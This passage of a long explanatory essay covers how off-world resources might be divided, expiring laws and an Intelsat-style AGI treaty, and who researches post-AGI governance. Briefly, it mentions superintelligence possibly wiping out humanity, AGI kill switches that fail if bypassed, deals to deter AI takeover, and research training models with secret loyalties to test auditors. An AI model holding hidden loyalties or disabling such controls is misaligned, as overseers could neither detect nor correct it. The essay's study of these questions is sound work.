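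Within the solar system, attackers may have the advantage. Millidge's earlier essay, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), notes that in peacetime everyone can see where everyone else's habitats are, so a secret strike on all of them at once could be "devastating and total." Military writers disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in the space around Earth today. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better weapons, manoeuvring and tracking favour them. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that the general belief in offence-dominance is mistaken and drives states into arms races.

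New settlements around other stars would at first be more like present-day Earth than Wiblin's scattered galaxy. They would have a few fixed sites, little industry and no way to retaliate. A claim to a star would therefore be easiest to overturn in its first decades, which is when a state that expected to lose the race would have the strongest reason to attack.

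## How could off-world resources be divided fairly?

States have less reason to attack a rival's claim if they accept the rule that produced it. Without an agreed rule, Forethought expects "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to grab a resource holds it indefinitely. The strongest powers could also divide the resources between themselves quickly. According to *Carving up the future*, Spain and Portugal finished negotiating a treaty that divided the Americas only 15 months after Columbus's return in March 1493. They did so without maps or a consensus that he had found a new continent, and they gave the people who already lived there no say.

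The main alternatives to seizure are an auction, equal shares for everyone, common ownership under a governing body, and a division among groups with different values, who then trade.

### Seizing and selling

A first-come, first-served rule favours whoever can launch the most. Its classic defence comes from the philosopher John Locke, who argued that people come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A company that mines one small asteroid among millions meets that condition, but one that uses up the ice in the only icy crater near a base does not. Robert Nozick, who revived Locke's theory in the 1970s, pointed out that it doesn't settle whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

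The economic defence of property rights in space is that people invest only if they expect to keep the returns. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) estimated that President Trump's orders and other improvements to property rights could double private investment in space within eight years. This argument supports granting investors enough property to repay their investment, which for a cheap probe would be far less than a galaxy.

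The strongest objection to a race for resources is that it wastes them. *Risks from bad space governance* cites Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons", in which settlers spend enormous resources on expanding faster. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 19% sooner than one at 80%, but needs nine times the energy per kilogram. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that such a race could also favour groups that want only to acquire and consume, though it leaves open whether anyone could use enough of a star's energy for the waste to matter.

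An auction would replace the race with bidding. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how governments might sell permits to capture part of the Sun's energy, or fractional titles to stars. Economists have studied similar sales of radio spectrum, according to RFF's *Space Economics Workshop and Webinar Series*. But a seller needs the right to sell, and under the Outer Space Treaty no state has that right over a celestial body. Auctions also favour the rich, because bids depend on wealth as well as desire. A billionaire with a mild interest in Saturn could outbid a poor country that badly wanted it, and people not yet born can't bid at all. Sharing the proceeds equally would help, but the resources themselves would still go to the rich.

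### Equal shares

If eight billion people divided the Milky Way's 250 billion stars equally, each would get about 31. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would distribute claims to space widely and let people sell them. Equal shares would do most for people who own little now, but only if property rights survive superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to assume they will, since many goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to wipe humanity out. One commenter replies that AI that follows its developers' rules could leave money and law in place, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. If *On Owning Galaxies* is right, no rule for dividing space matters, so the dispute doesn't help anyone choose between rules.

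Letting people sell their claims to space resources creates a bigger problem. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares tradable claims to the vouchers that ordinary Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. In space, similar concentration could make lifespans unequal, as well as luxury. If usable energy determines how long a digital person can live, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than someone with one. The essay therefore proposes banning sales, loans secured on a share, and even thousand-year leases.

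A total ban would also prevent exchanges that help both sides. Someone who wants to live near Earth could not swap a distant star for a closer one. A narrower rule could let people swap one space resource for another but not sell it for money or goods on Earth, though people would probably find ways around it.

Private shares can also leave everyone worse off than cooperation would, even if nobody sells. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of their own copies at 1, a galaxy of other people's copies at 0, and a galaxy of happy strangers at 0.001, whoever creates it. Acting alone, everyone makes copies of themselves and gets 1. If they all created happy strangers instead, each would get a million times 0.001, or 1,000. Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be spread fairly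 widely, but that people would need ways to commit jointly to projects they all value.

### Common ownership

Under common ownership, a governing body would license the use of space and share the benefits. Countries that can't reach space would gain, as would whoever controlled the body. *Star Wars*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, makes the political case for this approach and argues that until recently the Outer Space Treaty was understood to bar private as well as national appropriation. The strongest objection is that a country able to take resources on its own has little reason to submit to such a body. Governments have tried three regimes for resources outside national territory, with very different results.

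The International Seabed Authority, created under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, licenses deep-seabed mining on behalf of humanity. A company needs a state to sponsor it. In the original scheme, the company proposes an area big enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority reserves half for developing countries or its own mining company. Since the applicant doesn't know which half it will keep, it has reason to divide the area fairly. In 1994, to win over rich countries, governments dropped compulsory technology transfers. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but by 2025 it had neither finished its rules for commercial mining nor approved a mine. The United States never joined the Convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under an American law instead.

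Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica before the 1959 Antarctic Treaty froze their claims and barred new ones. Only the about 30 states that do substantial research there can vote. They negotiated a mining convention in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and a 1991 protocol banned mining altogether. The ban has held, though it has been fairly easy to keep because nobody has found minerals there that would be profitable to extract. From 2048, any voting state can call for a review.

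A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same point on Earth, so broadcasters want positions there. A government files for a position and frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and must avoid interfering with earlier filers. It loses its priority if no satellite is operating within seven years. For some frequencies, the union instead reserves capacity for every country. Hundreds of satellites share the orbit under these rules without anyone owning it, but a country can profit by filing early. In 1988 Tonga, which had no satellites, applied for 16 positions, ended up with six and offered to rent them out.

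The orbital regime works largely because interference hurts the first operator to arrive as well as the second. An ice miner that can drill faster than its neighbour has no comparable reason to cooperate. Governments seem to find it easiest to give up resources they don't expect to use soon, as in Antarctica. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to last until other solar systems matter, so it may lose little by giving up its claims to them. It admits that this may not hold in practice.

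Philosophers and lawyers have adapted these regimes for space. James Schwartz proposes mining rights for states on the model of orbital slots, while Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, leans towards the seabed model. In 2019 a working group in The Hague, mostly lawyers, officials and companies, proposed an international register that would give a miner priority over a limited area for a limited time, with no compulsory payments to other countries. The Space Review describes a less conventional plan for "humanity's holding company for the Moon", with shares open to almost anyone and public services for members who accept its rules. For a lunar crater, the best mixture might be the Hague group's limits on time and area together with the seabed regime's reserved half, neither of which would require agreement about distant galaxies.

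### Dividing space among value systems

All these rules treat a unit of space as worth roughly the same to everyone. A different approach gives each group the parts it values most. This depends on moral trade, which Ord defines in *Moral Trade* as an exchange after which both sides think the world is better or their moral obligations are better met. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a scenario in which people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while a small group of utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Baum and Owe (2022) similarly propose in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* to preserve Earth and its vicinity for existing life and devote the rest to creating as much moral value as possible.

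Suppose group A values only the solar system, which counts as 1 unit. Group B values all resources equally, including 99 more units farther away. If they split everything in half, A gets half of what it values and B gets 50 units. A then trades its 49.5 distant units, which it doesn't value, for B's half of the solar system. A now has everything it values, and B has 99 units, almost twice as many as before.

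Groups gain most from trade when they want things that others don't. Two groups that both want every galaxy for worship, but of different gods, have little to trade and can do no better than split the galaxies. Some groups that want the same resources can share them, because a society could be both very blissful, as one group wants, and very wise, as another wants. Forethought thinks such sharing is unlikely when each group wants to turn every resource into one highly specific thing.

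B may also be many groups. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 ends up with altruistic aims on this scale, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people whose desire for resources never tails off. The others may want galaxies for themselves. A's trade would still work, but the altruists might get only about one of the 99 distant units. This is the strongest reason to doubt that trade alone would produce a very good future.

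*Stratified Utopia* describes a cosmos arranged in layers by what different values require, and puts the chance of something like it at only about 5%. A commenter on the piece expects any war over the cosmos to end with one winner taking everything.

### Threats, power and a third group

B could threaten to ruin the solar system unless A hands over its distant units for nothing. If A gives in, it keeps half of the solar system and B has 99.5 units. B gains only half a unit more than it would from honest trade, while A gets only half of its ideal outcome. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A has nothing it values and B has 49.5 units. Forethought warns that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad outcomes count for more than good ones. Decent groups might also lose most of their resources to extortion because they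 wouldn't make threats themselves.

The bargain can work even if B is much more powerful, because A wants so little. Suppose they would otherwise fight for everything and B had a 90% chance of winning. A could expect 0.1 units from fighting and B 90, so both would still prefer the bargain, which gives them 1 and 99. B would do better by fighting only if its chance of winning were above 99%.

Two powers that want the same things have less room to bargain. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1. If each values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so 5,000 each is far better. Both would accept an even split as long as neither side's chance of winning exceeded about 92%. At 95%, the stronger side would demand at least 6,300 units. But a power that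 valued every extra unit equally would refuse an even split as soon as the odds moved in its favour. Either agreement would also have to hold after one side became able to take everything, so Forethought suggests that the two powers grow in step, with neither able to win by a single betrayal.

Now there is also a group C, which thinks B's plans for the distant units are monstrous. Each group starts with a third of everything. A can still get the whole solar system by splitting its 33 distant units equally between B and C, but B ends up with 49.5 distant units instead of 99. C has kept half of the distant resources from B but can't stop B from using the other half.

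| What happens | A (ideal: 1) | B (ideal: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trade | 0.5 | 50 |
| Equal split, then trade | 1 | 99 |
| B seizes everything first | 0 | 100 |
| A gives in to B's threat | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| B carries out the threat | 0 | 49.5 |
| C has an equal share and trades too | 1 | 49.5 |

If a majority can ban uses of space, C could instead offer A its third of the solar system in return for a vote against B. B could make the same offer, and A, which cares least about the distant galaxies, would decide what happened to them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the concern that majorities may ban the best things in the universe. It compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might regard as bans on the best goods money can buy. But if B's plans really are monstrous, the ban is the best outcome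 in the example.

### Limits that no rule sets

A ban on cruelty would be hard to enforce between stars. If only one star system in a billion turned to cruelty, the Milky Way would contain about 250 such systems. *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that each departing probe carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to control the colony. The AI would stop astronomical suffering, theft of other people's resources and any attempt to destroy the universe. It could also enforce trades. Without it, someone in the Andromeda galaxy could break a promise to use resources as a partner on Earth wished, and the partner wouldn't find out for more than two million years. A swap of ownership, like the one between A and B, doesn't depend on such promises.

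The nightwatchman would be an extreme form of lock-in, and a fault shared by every copy could endanger every colony. Its proponents would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that it would enforce only the narrow code. Someone would also have to define cruelty first. *AI 2040* suggests that AI might be competent enough at philosophy to solve such problems, but concedes that this may not happen by default.

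Future people need someone to hold resources back for them. *AI 2040* tentatively suggests releasing 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and each further 1,000 light years later. Because the Milky Way is roughly flat, the first allocation would cover only about 1% of the area within 10,000 light years. But if later shares go to each person, people could copy themselves to gain more, just as AI systems could to gain votes. The essay suggests counting clones as one owner, but that wouldn't stop a company from creating a billion unrelated digital minds just before a distribution. Fixing the number of shares in advance would remove the incentive to do this, but anyone created later would get no share.

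Some places might belong to nobody. In 2019 the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed using at most an eighth of the solar system's accessible resources and leaving the rest as wilderness. They calculated that at 3.5% growth a year, industry would take about 400 years to use an eighth but only another 60 to use the rest, because three doublings turn an eighth into the whole. If AI-run industry doubled every year, those 60 years would shrink to three, so the limit would have to be in force well before anyone came near it.

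The power to revise the division also becomes less useful with distance. Governments could renegotiate their shares of the Moon every twenty years, but new rules from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach a nightwatchman in Andromeda, even one built to accept them.

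## Should the first decisions be made temporary?

Governments may have to decide whom an automated army obeys, or who may mine Mercury, before anyone knows the right answer, but they could make those first decisions temporary. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period unless people vote to renew them. It finds this most compelling for questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources.

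### Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not bind those who come after them. He based the limit on a mortality table, according to which half the adults alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. After 19 years, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead, and Jefferson thought only force could keep it in effect. He wanted public debts to lapse too. Otherwise, he argued, Louis XV could have borrowed from Genoa, spent the money on feasting and left the next generation to pay interest for ever.

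Jefferson argued that giving a law an expiry date is better than relying on later generations to repeal it. A majority that wants to repeal a law has to overcome factions, bribery and unequal representation, whereas opponents of a law that is about to expire only have to prevent its renewal.

James Madison replied in February 1790 (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*) that the same obstacles would stop people from renewing good laws. He argued that because most property rights depend on ordinary legislation, property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people who hoped to gain from new rules would fight those who did well under the old ones. A government might also expire with no successor ready. He added that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens, since a generation that borrows to repel an invasion also protects its grandchildren. Still, he thought expiry dates were useful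 in some cases and liked the principle as a curb on people who impose unjust burdens on their successors.

They disagreed mainly about what should happen when people can't agree, and an automated army makes Madison's worry more serious. Suppose a law that makes military robots obey the supreme court expires while parliament is deadlocked. The robots will still obey somebody, probably whoever holds the passwords. Letting powers expire but keeping the limits on them would be safer. The president would then lose the authority to use the robots at home, but the court could still forbid their use.

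Jefferson's way of setting the period would also fail if people stopped dying, because a law would expire only after most of the adults who passed it had died. New citizens would still live under rules they had no vote on. A law could instead lapse once those citizens outnumbered those who could have voted on it. But if digital citizens multiplied 25-fold a year, the law would lapse after about 11 weeks, which is far too short for any constitution.

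### Years or computation

If an intelligence explosion made change ten times faster, two centuries' worth of change at today's pace would happen before anyone had to review a law with a 20-year limit. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had performed a certain amount of computation.

Suppose the limit is the amount that today's computers would perform in 20 years. If computing power grows steadily by a factor of g each year, the law expires after t years, where

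(gᵗ − 1) ÷ ln g = 20.

The review would come after 3.2 years with 2.5-fold growth, 1.3 years with 25-fold growth, and the full 20 years with no growth. It would therefore come earlier if AI took off than if it didn't.

The drawback is that whoever owns the data centres controls when a review happens. A government could postpone one by hiding some of its computation. Faster computers also don't make people think faster, and 1.3 years is barely enough time to elect a convention and let it debate. A law could guarantee a minimum number of months for debate once the limit was near.

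### Intelsat

Forethought's main example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. According to its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. It wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, would otherwise build a system mainly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations.

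European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected Europe's position to strengthen as the American lead shrank, so American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Because the hardest disputes could wait, the founders signed in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

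Votes depended on expected use. The United States started with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the US share, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. If certain decisions about budgets, contracts or launches stayed stuck for 60 days, 8.5 points were enough, which Canada, Japan and Australia could together supply.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and a conference soon afterwards. It aimed to have the new terms in force by January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in effect until they were replaced, so the United States could have kept its majority by stalling. The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

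By then the other members had gained a good deal of power. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Intelsat began with 11 countries, had 69 when the talks opened and 79 when they ended 27 months later. The newcomers wanted the organisation to be international rather than American. COMSAT gave way partly because it expected its share of the votes to fall anyway, as other countries' use of the system grew faster than America's. Japan and Australia produced the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970.

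The last column of the table describes a draft treaty from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which borrows heavily from Intelsat.

| | Intelsat, interim terms (1964) | Intelsat, permanent terms (1973) | Draft treaty for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who runs the work | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a six-year transition | One or more companies under contract |
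| Rival systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a non-binding review | Members need permission to train the largest models elsewhere |
| When the terms should end | January 1970, but they continue until replaced | No set date | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner |

The United States lost less in 1973 than the fall in its votes suggests. During the interim years it had settled the question it cared about most, the type of satellite, by choosing geostationary ones, which poor countries could use with cheaper ground stations. That choice outlasted its majority. The United States also controlled the rockets. U. Alexis Johnson explained in a January 1971 letter, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that it would promise in advance to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly supported it. He saw only the remotest chance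 of such a vote if the United States was opposed.

Europe could wait in 1964 because the American lead was likely to shrink, but an intelligence explosion might widen that lead. The countries that make chips and chip-making machines have their greatest leverage before AGI exists, so a promise to renegotiate afterwards is worth less to them than it was to Europe. Forethought concedes that if American dominance grew, the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

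To preserve the allies' leverage, the draft treaty would give every founding member a switch that can shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows, each member would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before the model could be used. These safeguards work only if nobody can disable or bypass them first.

The draft also sets a deadline for permanent terms but doesn't specify what happens if the members miss it. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any new agreement. If the old terms continued, it could keep its majority by doing nothing. If they lapsed, nobody would have lawful authority over the most powerful technology in the world. A better treaty would name the fallback in advance, for example by cutting the American share to 40% at the deadline unless the members had agreed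 on something else. The United States would then lose votes by stalling, but it would also have less reason to sign.

### Do laws with expiry dates expire?

In the late 1970s, American campaigners promoted "sunset" laws as a way to shrink government. These laws end an agency or programme unless legislators renew it. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislators extended most of them. By contrast, a study of the Israeli parliament, summarised by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), found that most of its temporary laws had expired. Their share of legislation had also risen, from 3.5% in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth.

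The difference may lie in what was due to expire. A temporary law can deal with a problem that passes, whereas an agency has staff and clients who will lobby for its survival. Still, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) associates sunsets on agencies with more consistent gains than other kinds of sunset, though the gains varied a lot between states. The data cover 1963 to 2022, according to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works. Jones and Quandt conclude that sunsets work when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal takes a deliberate decision, and that otherwise the date is only symbolic.

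A board in charge of superintelligence would have an exceptionally strong interest in its own renewal. Unlike Intelsat's interim managers, it would also have superhuman help in arguing for renewal.

Expiry clauses can also help bad laws to pass. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* finds that Israeli government bills with expiry clauses pass significantly more often than government bills in general, and that governments have used them to overcome objections and evade scrutiny. Gersen, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, examined American laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when legislators were also responding to a newly recognised risk. He acknowledges the political dangers but thinks temporary laws should be the rule in some fields.

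### Limits on space that start later

For space, Forethought suggests rules that would start later as well as rules that would expire. Under an "if-then" agreement, states would promise now to restrict the use of space resources once a particular event occurred, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Until then, companies could mine lunar ice freely. Afterwards, states might ban claims above a certain size or require several governments to approve them.

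Nobody yet knows who will be ahead, so each government has some reason to agree now to limit whoever is. But the trigger for the agreement is hard to define. An intelligence explosion could begin inside one company's data centres, and the leading country would have a motive to deny it. Forethought's draft AGI treaty lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived, and a space agreement could do the same. The 1% threshold is easier to observe, but the space economy would reach it much sooner if satellite television and navigation were counted than if only mining and manufacturing were. The threshold might also leave little time to act if the space economy were doubling every year.

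Forethought also proposes a clause for any new space law or treaty that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, depend on international agreement. The clause could exempt missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. Forethought thinks negotiators might accept it with little resistance, since few of them expect anyone to go. Inspection would be hard because a scientific probe could conceal a small self-copying machine. A government could also leave the treaty before launching. Even so, governments would give up almost nothing now by agreeing to the clause, and it would make a secret departure a clear breach instead of an arguable one.

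### Using the time

Temporary rules are useful only if people learn something before the rules expire. Ord and MacAskill have both supported a "long reflection", in which humanity, once reasonably safe from extinction, would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Viatopia, the intermediate society MacAskill proposes aiming for, is a looser goal because it doesn't require everyone to stop and think. Ordinary politics could continue, with elections, disputes and failed experiments, as long as nobody could impose an outcome by force.

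In either case, somebody has to restrain people who won't wait, and may not want to give up that power afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, favour an explicitly temporary AGI project because people will be better at designing a permanent one after more thought and with AI's help. They would also share control among several governments. If each leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian ambitions, and four would have to conspire, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But this treats the leaders' ambitions as independent, when the same opportunity to seize power would tempt all four. A leader without such ambitions might also join the conspiracy for fear of becoming its victim.

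The wait also favours whoever ignores it. If either the United States or China slows its AI research, the other could speed up in secret. Forethought answers that the leaders of both countries already have powerful positions and little reason to gamble them on a new world order. Good spies would soon discover cheating, and the other side could retaliate, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The threat of retaliation works only if nobody can win before being caught, and in an intelligence explosion a head start of a few months might be decisive.

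Forethought itself doubts that laws could slow purely software-based progress. Chip factories, power stations and rockets are much harder to hide than software. States therefore have a better chance of enforcing a delay in space than in AI research, but the research would probably come first.

### Ball's objection

Some people think early rules are the greater danger. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. Yet he argued in a September 2025 interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), that ambitious regulation could lock society into a bad order because nobody yet understood the technology or its economics well enough. Regulators might focus on rogue AI when the real problem was concentrated power. They might restrict open models, which anyone can run, and later find that these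 were the best protection against a few dominant companies. He also said industries would capture a central regulator to protect jobs, and asked why anyone should extend ageing institutions when AGI may make better ones possible.

He does support some early action, namely transparency rules and whistleblower protections, because they would help in almost any future. He opposed the California AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but backed its successor, SB 53, a year later, after new reasoning models had impressed him.

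An expiry clause answers only part of this, because it can end a bad rule but can't restore what the rule destroyed. If a five-year law drove every developer of open models out of business, some wouldn't return when it expired. Companies that had profited from the law would campaign to renew it, and the Israeli evidence suggests that the clause might have helped it pass. Expiry clauses are a better answer to Ball when the rule lets the alternatives survive, as a duty to publish safety tests would and a ban on open models would not.

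Waiting can also let a bad order become established. Ball himself says an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem. If one grew that large while legislators waited to understand the technology, its power would not end on a set date, as a temporary law does.

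## Who works on these questions today?

Perhaps a few dozen people in the known groups spend a large part of their time on post-AGI governance, value lock-in or space resources, though nobody has counted everyone who works on these questions. Forethought is the only sizeable group that works on all three.

### Forethought

Forethought is a non-profit company in Oxford. *Operations Associate / Manager*, a job advertisement it published in the summer of 2026, gave its size as 15 staff. In late November, its *About us* page listed nine researchers and five people in management and operations.

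It publishes a lot for its size. In Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, an appeal for donations from around the end of 2025, it counted more than 20 papers in its first year, including the work on coups and the "Better Futures" essays. The work continues, but the three questions have to compete with others for the same nine people. The appeal listed five likely topics for 2026:

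- the character that AI systems should have
- coups
- next steps from "Better Futures"
- deals with AI systems that might make a takeover less likely
- a first look at what could be done about space

Forethought's author page for William MacAskill lists a January series on an international AGI project and two March papers on AI character. In November, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, carried a podcast on American launch dominance a day after an essay on how AI models use extra computing time.

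Staffing looks thinnest on space. Neither of the two people most closely identified with Forethought's space work, Fin Moorhouse and Avi Parrack, is now on its staff list. Moorhouse, who wrote several of the main papers with MacAskill, was still a research fellow at Forethought in April 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* page, but he was not on the staff list in November. He may still have some tie, because Forethought also has affiliates and fellows. The latest space paper on his Forethought author page, *Fin Moorhouse*, is "Space Debris and Launch Denial", from December 2025. Parrack has left, since the newsletter introduced him in November as someone who "was" a researcher at Forethought.

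### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the fullest case that AI could make institutions permanent, but none of them is on Forethought's staff list. At Forethought, MacAskill is the main person working on the subject.

Formation Research set out to study lock-in as a whole. Its founder tried projects lasting from a day to several months, and found that Forethought was already doing the conceptual work "much better and faster". According to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, the group will now work only on secret loyalties for six to twelve months, training models to have one and testing whether auditors can detect it. In 2026 it was still hiring its founding team. This focus makes sense for a tiny group that wants results it can hand to AI companies, but it leaves even fewer people asking how long a regime could last once it had seized power.

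Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University, who led the study of ChatGPT users' narrowing range of concepts, works on gradual value lock-in.

### Constitutions and the loss of human influence

A separate group of researchers studies the slow loss of human influence. Jan Kulveit leads a research group at Charles University in Prague. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, then helped organise a workshop in July 2025 on what a stable civilisation after AGI might look like.

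The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists thirteen talks, ten of which ran for eight minutes or less. Two of the talks formed a debate. Political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued from history that technological competition can push states to strip away their citizens' protections. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied with a game-theoretic model in which citizens can keep their welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

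Duvenaud thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive AGI. He wished he had pressed the speakers at the July workshop for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because that would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking is. He also worried that the event would give the impression that experts were "calmly handling the situation." The organisers announced another workshop for that December in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The July workshop produced recordings rather than papers, so it is hard to tell from outside how much work goes on between such events.

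Constitutional design in the stricter sense has no comparable centre. The political economist Andy Hall has written on Anthropic's constitution, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was tentatively listed on the December programme. Among the lawyers, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI in 2025, Caputo compared AI models with judges in 2026, and Kirthana Singh Khurana of the University of British Columbia compared misaligned AI with misbehaving corporations in a talk at the July workshop. The legal work is recent and comes in single papers by people who mostly don't build on one another. None of them has attempted a whole constitution for a state run by machines.

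### Space

In 2022, space governance seemed to be becoming a proper field. Bartu Kaleagasi and Gustavs Zilgalvis founded a think tank, and in *Announcing the Center for Space Governance* they thanked Moorhouse for bringing together the first group of interested people. The Space Futures Initiative followed in September, with three directors and plans for a research agenda and for student projects at Harvard and MIT.

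FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to longtermist causes, collapsed two months later. It had funded the Space Futures Initiative. In *Space Governance is not a cause area*, a researcher who posts as JordanStone (2025) recalled that many of the people involved then moved to AI safety or to preventing astronomical suffering. The initiative appears to have become inactive. Zilgalvis has since worked at the think tank RAND on the geopolitics and economics of AI.

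There was still some interest in 2024, when Jonas Vollmer gave a Foresight Institute talk titled *Post AGI Space Governance* at a workshop. Since then, most of the published work on how AGI changes what is at stake in space has come from Forethought or from people writing on forums in their own time.

### Counting heads

According to the best-known figures, from 80,000 Hours, 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but fewer than five work on its long-run questions, and their combined effort might equal that of one full-time worker. The larger number includes academics, corporate forecasters and the staff of national and international space agencies, so it covers a lot of work on debris and arms control.

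80,000 Hours first published the profile on 14 February 2022. The current version includes satellite statistics from mid-2025 but doesn't date its headcount estimate, and a footnote still lists Moorhouse, the profile's author, as working at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The estimate is therefore probably from 2022. JordanStone gave a newer estimate in a comment from 2025 or earlier, reporting that lists of people working on space governance from a longtermist perspective usually have 10 to 15 names, equivalent to about three full-time researchers.

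| Estimate | People | Full-time equivalent | What one full-time recruit would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| All space governance, probably 2022 | 400–500 | No estimate | About 0.2% more people |
| Long-run questions, probably 2022 | Fewer than 5 | About 1 | Over 20% more people, about 100% more work |
| Long-run questions, by 2025 | 10–15 | About 3 | 7–10% more people, about 33% more work |

Going by the newer figures in the last column, the average person on the list spends between a fifth and a third of their time on the subject. Counting people instead of hours therefore makes the field look three to five times as crowded. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may be because a different person did the counting.

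JordanStone is about 90% sure of knowing everyone in the field but won't publish names without permission, so nobody else can check the list. Some of the work is also unpublished, including JordanStone's rebuilt version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model for dismantling Mercury, which uses different assumptions about materials and building times. JordanStone has held it back because it isn't finished and because it might be dangerous to show that collecting the Sun's energy is easier than people thought.

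Researchers are also hard to count because their work can fall under more than one label. The Berkman Klein Center included Moorhouse's April 2026 talk at Harvard in its AI governance series. Tom Davidson works mostly on coups and the speed of AI progress, but he spent a podcast episode on whether the United States could lock rivals out of orbit. A count of AI governance researchers would include both men, while a count of space governance researchers might include either, both or neither. JordanStone has argued that space governance is better understood as a speciality, like international policy, that people bring to other problems such as great-power conflict, in which case a separate headcount wouldn't mean much.

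Other specialists never mention AGI, but their findings bear on these questions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured how long constitutions last, and no longtermist has produced better evidence on this. Steven Freeland's UN working group is negotiating the rules on lunar mining that later rules will have to build on or replace. MIT Media Lab's *The MIT SEI Space Governance Collaborative* studies how people negotiate and make decisions in simulated settlements off Earth. Jacob Haqq-Misra, who is profiled on Blue Marble Space Institute of Science's *About us* page, wrote *Sovereign Mars*. Hundreds of people work on the three questions if specialists like these are included, but only a few dozen ask what AGI changes.

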